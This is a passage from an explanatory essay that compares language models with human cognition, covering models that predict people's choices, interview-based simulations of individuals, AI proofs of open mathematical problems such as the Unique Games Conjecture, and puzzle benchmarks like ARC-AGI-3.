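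In a second task, players chose between two machines, and the better one became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played alone it switched only weakly, and in some runs never. Llama's play was closer to the expected switch. Namazova and colleagues compared both models with choices from a standard learning formula, not with people's choices, so this part of the study does not directly measure how human the models were. The third task used human data. Players sorted cards by a rule they had to guess, which changed without warning. Centaur had not been trained on this task, and it made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

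Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in a critique also titled *Centaur*, object that nobody had tested the model severely. Psych-101 includes tests of memory for lists of digits, and Centaur predicted people's answers in them better than a specialised model did. According to a lecture by Peters (2025), *Large-scale models*, Bowers and colleagues then gave Centaur longer lists, and it recalled up to 64 digits perfectly, far more than the seven or so that most people manage. Human memory also fails gradually, while Centaur either kept a whole list or lost it.

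Bowers and colleagues add that even a model that passed such tests might explain nothing, because successful prediction is not an explanation. This is right about Centaur itself, but a good predictor can help someone else find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after reading ratings from four experts. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple proposed rule did not. People had made these choices by preferring the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers changed the rule to weigh the number of ratings against the experts' reliability, and the new rule fitted the data as well as Centaur did. People could read and test this rule, unlike Centaur's billions of numbers.

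When Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, the Centaur team had not responded to its questions about Liu and Ding's findings. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the magazine that the findings cover four tasks and so do not refute the wider research programme, but that they do shift the burden of proof.

### A smaller model with stated mechanisms

Two of Centaur's authors have since built a model that meets some of the objections. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, combined several established ideas about memory and learning in a model called CORE. It stores associations, lets them fade, and learns from the difference between what happens and what its memory predicts. Reduced to one number, the rule is

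new memory = *α* × old memory + *β* × (event − *α* × old memory)

where *α* controls forgetting and *β* the speed of learning. If the old memory is 10, *α* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.5, the memory first fades to 9. An event of 15 then comes as a surprise of 6, and the new memory is 12. In CORE both *α* and *β* depend on the context, and several layers of such memories feed into one another.

Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7 million choices from 137 experiments. It predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although Centaur has about 100,000 times as many parameters. The comparison may favour CORE, because it was trained on Psych-201, which includes many experiments missing from Psych-101, Centaur's training set.

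Binz and Schulz also let CORE make choices by itself and checked whether they showed the effects the original experimenters had reported. CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects. It did best on exploration, with 11 out of 11, and worst on language and social judgement, with 7 out of 12. Binz and Schulz think many of the language and social tasks need knowledge from outside the laboratory, which CORE lacks because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments.

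This is better evidence about mechanism than Centaur provides, because each part of CORE has a stated function and researchers can remove it. Without its layers, CORE reproduced only 22 effects. But even if the model needs a part, people may not have that part. The 67 effects also came from the collection of experiments used to build the model, so they provide little evidence about how well it would predict new kinds of behaviour.

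### Copies of particular people

A model could predict people's choices in general and still imitate any particular person poorly. Many researchers try to imitate an individual by giving a language model a description of that person. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test whether this works for single choices. They added facts such as age, gender, nationality, education and diagnoses to the transcripts, and the predictions hardly changed. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, depending on the model.

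A longer account of someone's life helps more, at least with opinions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants described their lives and views, answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. A language model then read the material about one person and answered new questions as that person would. A revised version of the study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the answers in that version matched the participants' own on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

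| Source of the answers | Matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations built from basic facts about a person were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Their answers matched those of a simulation of no particular person more often than those of the person they were meant to copy. Adding the interview and survey answers reversed this.

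An ordinary statistical method that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions scored 72.6 per cent, about the same as the best of these simulations. The simulations did not require those answers, so a researcher could use simulations for a question that nobody has answered. A smaller language model, trained on other participants' answers and given each person's interview and surveys, reached 75.2 per cent.

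### Why the ceiling is not 100 per cent

When asked again two weeks later, the participants gave the same answer only about four times in five. Some had changed their minds, and others had no firm opinion or read the question differently. The violinists in Indianapolis were even less consistent when they compared the same pair of violins twice. No interview could reveal how a person whose answers vary like this would answer on a particular day.

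The second set of answers therefore shows how well a perfect copy should do. A duplicate of a participant, asked the same questions, would waver as the participant does and match the first answers about as often as the participant's own second answers did. A simulation that scores 73 per cent is much closer to that standard than to 100 per cent.

A pure predictor could in principle score higher than the person. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten, at random. Two of that person's answers agree with probability

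0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If a person answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time, a program that always answers "yes" will be right 90 per cent of the time. It predicts the person better than a duplicate would, because a duplicate would also waver. The person's consistency is therefore the right ceiling for a copy's score, but a higher score would not indicate a better copy.

Dividing a simulation's score by the person's own consistency can also make the simulation look better than it is. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that interview-based simulations reached 85 per cent of participants' consistency. But in Park and colleagues' revised figures, predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75 per cent on the same measure (59.3 ÷ 79.5). A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the common answer's score and the person's own consistency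 the simulation closes. Simulations based on the interview alone close half the gap, and those based on both the interview and surveys close two-thirds.

### Averages, experiments and money

A simulation can be wrong about many individuals and still get the average right if its errors cancel out. Park and colleagues found that the errors cancelled only partly. When the simulations used the interview and survey answers, the average answer to a question was off by 0.16 standard deviations, about half the error of simulations based on basic facts. The simulated people were also too alike. The spread of their answers was 87 per cent of the real spread, and each simulated person's political views were more consistent with one another than a real person's are.

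The European study tested averages for groups. On questions the model had not trained on, its answers differed from the survey results by 4.5 percentage points, so about one answer in 22 would have to change for the two to match. Using the national result for every group gave an error of 5.6 points. Most of the accuracy therefore came from predicting national opinion, and simulating groups removed about a fifth of the remaining error.

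In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the treatments that affected people most also tended to affect the simulations most, with a correlation of 0.92, but the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who planned a study from that simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

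The simulations failed most clearly on the games with real money, in which players decided how much to share with others or whether to trust them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The interviews did not improve the predictions. The simulated players were too rational, making choices closer than people's to the ones that earn the most money.

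Park and colleagues suggest that an interview reveals the values people express, but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This would explain why the same two-hour interviews helped predict people's opinions but not their choices in games. A sample of behaviour can support a copy only to the extent that it contains clues to the behaviour being tested, so samples that cover more kinds of behaviour might support better copies. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model that predicts a person's choices in one task from their record in another. Its predictions were slightly better with the right person's record than with shuffled records.

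Even a correct answer may come from a process unlike the person's. One of the survey questions asks whether the participant has a supervisor at work. A simulation can read that someone is a full-time student, infer that students seldom have jobs and answer "no", whereas the student knows the answer without inferring it. If the student took an evening job and did not mention it, their answers would differ. For about one question in ten, the participant had already stated the answer in the interview and the simulation only had to find it. These simulations imitate people, often usefully, but their success is not evidence that anyone has copied a mind.

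For the same reason, we can infer little from these models' failures about AI systems that people build to solve problems. Recalling 64 digits or earning more money in a game is a fault in a model of human behaviour, but would be a strength in almost any other machine. Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that the extra training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that the gap has grown in newer models. They think this is partly because developers reward correct reasoning, which replaces the human errors the model had picked up from text. We also can't infer from Centaur's insensitivity to instructions that such assistants would ignore them, because Centaur was rewarded in training for predicting what a participant would do, while assistants are rewarded for doing what the user asks.

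## AI systems on new mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

Companies train a language model to continue text that people wrote before they turn it into an assistant. This encourages the common view that machine intelligence approximates the human behaviour in its training data and fails outside that data, much as the quadratic fitted to three measurements of gravity gave wrong values at greater distances.

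Whether this is true depends on what "beyond" means. A sum that a network never saw in training is only a new example of a known kind of problem, while a game whose rules nobody explains may be a new kind. People who doubt that a machine could be original usually have in mind a third possibility, a problem whose solution needs an idea that appears nowhere in the training text.

### Hundreds of open problems

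On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal model produced them, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours' thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372, the model solved 63 per cent completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. 42 per cent had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the other proofs within days.

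Nobody had written down solutions to these problems, so the model can't have looked them up. Block said that a machine with general methods would find replies nobody had put into it, and these proofs are such replies. The model failed on some 3,600 other problems, but people had not solved those either, so the failures don't show a limit specific to machines.

The count alone doesn't show that the model had new ideas. Its training text presumably contained many theorems and proofs, so an open problem could be a new example of a familiar kind. Someone who knows the field has to read a proof to find out whether it contains a new idea.

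### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns large systems of equations of the form

*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ = *b* (mod *p*)

where "mod *p*" means that the numbers wrap around at *p*. Some systems have no perfect solution. If *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 1 and *x*₂ − *x*₃ = 1, then *x*₁ − *x*₃ must be 2, so a third equation that makes it 1 will fail.

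When a perfect solution exists, it is easy to find. We can choose any value for *x*₁, and each equation then fixes the next variable. But if even 1 per cent of the equations are wrong, a long chain of these steps will include a wrong one. Khot conjectured that, for a large enough *p*, it is *NP-hard* to satisfy even 1 per cent of the equations when some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The number *p* has to be large because random guessing satisfies one equation in *p*.

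Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture matters because it implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is NP-hard.

Researchers usually prove such a result by rewriting a known NP-hard problem as a system of equations. They encode parts of a possible solution as long lists of entries, and the equations test whether each list is a valid encoding. Each equation in a unique game has only two variables, so it can compare only two entries. One way to do this is a *noise test*, which checks whether two entries that answer nearly identical questions agree.

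A well-known code, the Hadamard code, does badly on a noise test. For a message made of 0s and 1s, it lists whether the number of 1s is odd or even in every possible set of positions. Suppose the message contains 100 ones, and the tester changes the set slightly by adding or removing each position with a probability of 1 per cent. The answer changes whenever the tester adds or removes an odd number of 1s, which happens with probability

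(1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.43

So a correct encoding gives conflicting answers almost half the time. The long code instead lists the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message. It passes the noise test but is enormous. For a message of ten 0s and 1s, the Hadamard code has 1,024 entries and the long code has 2¹⁰²⁴, or more than 10³⁰⁸.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had been working on the conjecture since about 2009. On the day of the release she wrote to Scott Aaronson, her husband and colleague, that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She did not recognise it as the long code or a shorter relative of it, and said the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

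Moshkovitz first identified the new code as the innovation after a few hours' reading, which alone would be weak evidence of novelty. She then spent weeks on the proof with Khot, other specialists and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. She still considers the new code the innovation in the abstract of a later talk, which *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces. She now calls it "Hadamard with a noise test". According to Aaronson, her lecture showed where earlier attempts using the long code and the Hadamard code got stuck, and how the new code, which is based on a tree, avoids the limitations of both.

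The new name makes the code sound less strange because it joins two ideas that specialists knew well. But the ordinary Hadamard code fails the test, so joining them required a construction that the specialists had not found. Moshkovitz had always believed the conjecture and was glad to see it confirmed, but that gave her no reason to exaggerate the novelty of a proof that a machine found before she could. Of the year's proofs, this is the clearest example of a machine producing an idea that was probably not in its training text.

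People might also have found a proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who heard rumours of OpenAI's result and rushed to publish a milestone of their own.

### New ideas and new combinations

An earlier OpenAI result relied more clearly on known tools. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best arrangement. In May 2026 a model found a better one. OpenAI explains that Erdős's arrangement can be understood through numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, a field that seemed to have little to do with the problem.

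The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports the mathematician Thomas Bloom's explanation of why people had missed this. A person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, suspect that Erdős was wrong, think of moving his construction into other number systems, and know a specialised theory well enough to do it. Bloom credits the AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. The mathematician Will Sawin adds that the obvious version of the idea, taking larger and larger pieces of one number system, fails because it leads back to Erdős's result. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step.

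Recombination is a fair description of the tools used here, and someone who thinks machines only approximate human work could say they expected it. But a great deal of human mathematics also uses known tools in unexpected places. If recombination counts as staying within the training data, this view no longer distinguishes machines from most mathematicians.

AI results are also not limited to what experts already believe. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^ω steps, and the schoolbook method gives ω = 3. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that the best possible value is 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. Bill Gasarch had thought the best value might be 9/4, but he writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*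 (2026) that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. A system that only repeated the prevailing opinion would have looked for a proof that ω is 2.

The year's most famous proof is harder to judge. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He produced the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day, after volunteers had compared the statement with the standard one and run the proof through several independent checkers.

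A proof checker can establish that every step follows, but not whether any of the ideas are new. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result used many things people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought the Riemann proof had "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, another mathematician, thought it was too early to say how much of the Riemann proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

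### Puzzles without instructions

All these problems came with a precise statement. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games, tests what a system does without one. A player gets no instructions and has to try moves to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with people.

When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched its test in March, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

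The same model gained almost 30 points from a change in the set-up, so its lower score can't be entirely due to an inability to work out the rules. People did not need an adapted version, but a game with coloured shapes and a few controls already suits them fairly well.

The rise in scores since March is less clear evidence of how well models handle unfamiliar problems. In March the games were a new kind of problem for the models, and people who had never seen them did far better. By November developers had had eight months to study the published examples and could have trained their models on similar games. The scores could have risen because the newer models are better at unfamiliar puzzles in general, or because these puzzles had become familiar. The same doubt applies to the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored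 95.8 per cent.

A better test would give a model that does well on ARC-AGI-3 its first attempt at a quite different kind of game. If the model started near zero again while people did not, that would support the view that its success depends on practice with each kind of game.

### Work that a computer can check

Besides training models on human text, developers now have a model attempt a problem many times, use a computer to mark the attempts, and adjust the model to make the methods that worked more likely. This suits mathematics, where the software Lean can check a proof, and games, where a program can tell whether a player has won. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* predicts that AI will beat people at any task with sufficiently clear criteria for success.

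Defenders of the original view can reply that this training has widened the training range without removing the limit. They can argue that a model that has practised on an enormous variety of problems with checkable answers is still working inside that range when it proves a new theorem.

The reply may well be right about where the models' ability comes from, but it changes the claim. A model that learns from its own marked attempts can pick up methods that no person has used, so human behaviour no longer limits what it can do. The limit would instead be what somebody can check. If this revised claim is right, models will do much worse where answers cannot be marked quickly.

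Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This gap also appears within individual proofs. Lean verified the Unique Games proof, but Moshkovitz found its citations irrelevant and confusing and thought nobody could read it without help from an AI. Claude also explained the Riemann proof in ordinary language, but the explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to release it because he considered it unreadable.

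These failures don't fit the original view either. The training text included many clearly written papers but no proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, so a system that could only approximate human work should have explained known mathematics well and failed to prove the conjecture. Nearly the reverse happened. Whether the work can be checked explains the pattern better. But part of the gap may reflect where developers have put their effort, and they could narrow it by finding ways to train models on readers' judgements.

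Other failures have more to do with what people never write down. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid body in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Most people move easily but could not describe how they adjust each joint, so text contains little for a model to learn from. Here the training range does seem to matter a good deal, although an untrained person steering a robot by sending it commands might also do badly.

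### Physics as it stood in 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing an AI system's originality by training it only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, 2026). The test wouldn't work on models with ordinary training data, which contains many descriptions of the theory.

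Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was already in print by 1911. He had published special relativity in 1905 and had since argued that gravity should bend light. Mathematicians had worked out how to calculate in curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. The idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time was still missing, as were the equations that express it.

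The anomaly in Mercury's orbit would give judges a way of marking the result. In general relativity, an orbit turns by an extra

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

each time round, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the length of the ellipse and *e* measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians, and 415 orbits in a century bring the total to 43 seconds of arc. A system with an equivalent theory should get the same figure even if its theory looked nothing like Einstein's.

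A success would be impressive only if the experimenters had been very careful, because a modern preface in an old book could reveal the idea, and so could a request for a theory in which space is curved. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on. The History LLMs project, led from the University of Zurich, has trained language models entirely on old text, with 1913 as the earliest cut-off. These models were trained on about 80 billion word-pieces, while Meta used around 15 trillion for its Llama 3.1 models. The Zurich models are meant for historical research and are too small to be a fair attempt at Hassabis's test. Their cut-off is also two years too late, since Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity in 1913.

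The proofs of 2026 could not have relied on leaked answers, because nobody knew the answers. But people had already stated the problems exactly, whereas Einstein had to decide what a theory of gravity should explain and which familiar assumptions to give up. Mathematicians call the corresponding part of their work theory building. It is not yet clear whether AI systems can do it, so Hassabis's test is still worth attempting.

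### Aircraft and birds

Aircraft illustrate a third possibility for machines, besides copying the way people think and merely imitating the results. A bird's flapping wings provide both lift and thrust, while an aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from engines. As Russell and Norvig note in their textbook, aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons. An aeroplane really flies, though it neither imitates a bird nor duplicates a bird's way of flying. At a broad level of description, the two even stay up by the same cause, which is pushing air downwards.

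AI systems can prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, yet they have trouble with explanations and with controlling a body. Their abilities are uneven in the way an aeroplane's are. An aeroplane can carry hundreds of people across an ocean but can't land on a branch, so someone who tested only one of these abilities would underestimate or overestimate how it compares with a bird.

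Problem-solving intelligence resembles flight in this respect, because a proof is correct however the system found it. Vergauwen and González's standard was persuasion, but Lean checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of whether it resembles a mathematician's work. The Unique Games proof seemed to one expert like the work of aliens, but it was correct. The systems that produced these proofs can therefore really solve mathematical problems, including some whose solutions people had not given them. It is still uncertain how far this ability extends to entirely new kinds of problems, or to work that nobody can readily check.

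The comparison fails in one respect, because language models learned from human writing and still use human mathematics, whereas engineers did not build aeroplanes by training them on recordings of birds. The models may also have picked up some human ways of reasoning. Bloom's remark about patience and breadth suggests that they work in a partly different way, but a very patient person with a very good memory might take the same steps. Finding out would require analysing a vastly larger model in the way that Nanda and colleagues analysed their small addition network.

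None of this bears directly on consciousness. Searle could deny that a machine understood its own perfect proof, as he denied that a computer would understand the answers it gave in Chinese, and integrated information theory already separates intelligence from experience. Even a functionalist, who might grant that some machine is conscious, would want to know how the machine was organised inside, which they could not learn from a list of the theorems it had proved. Proofs would become relevant if someone showed that finding them takes an organisation that also produces experience, but nobody has shown this.
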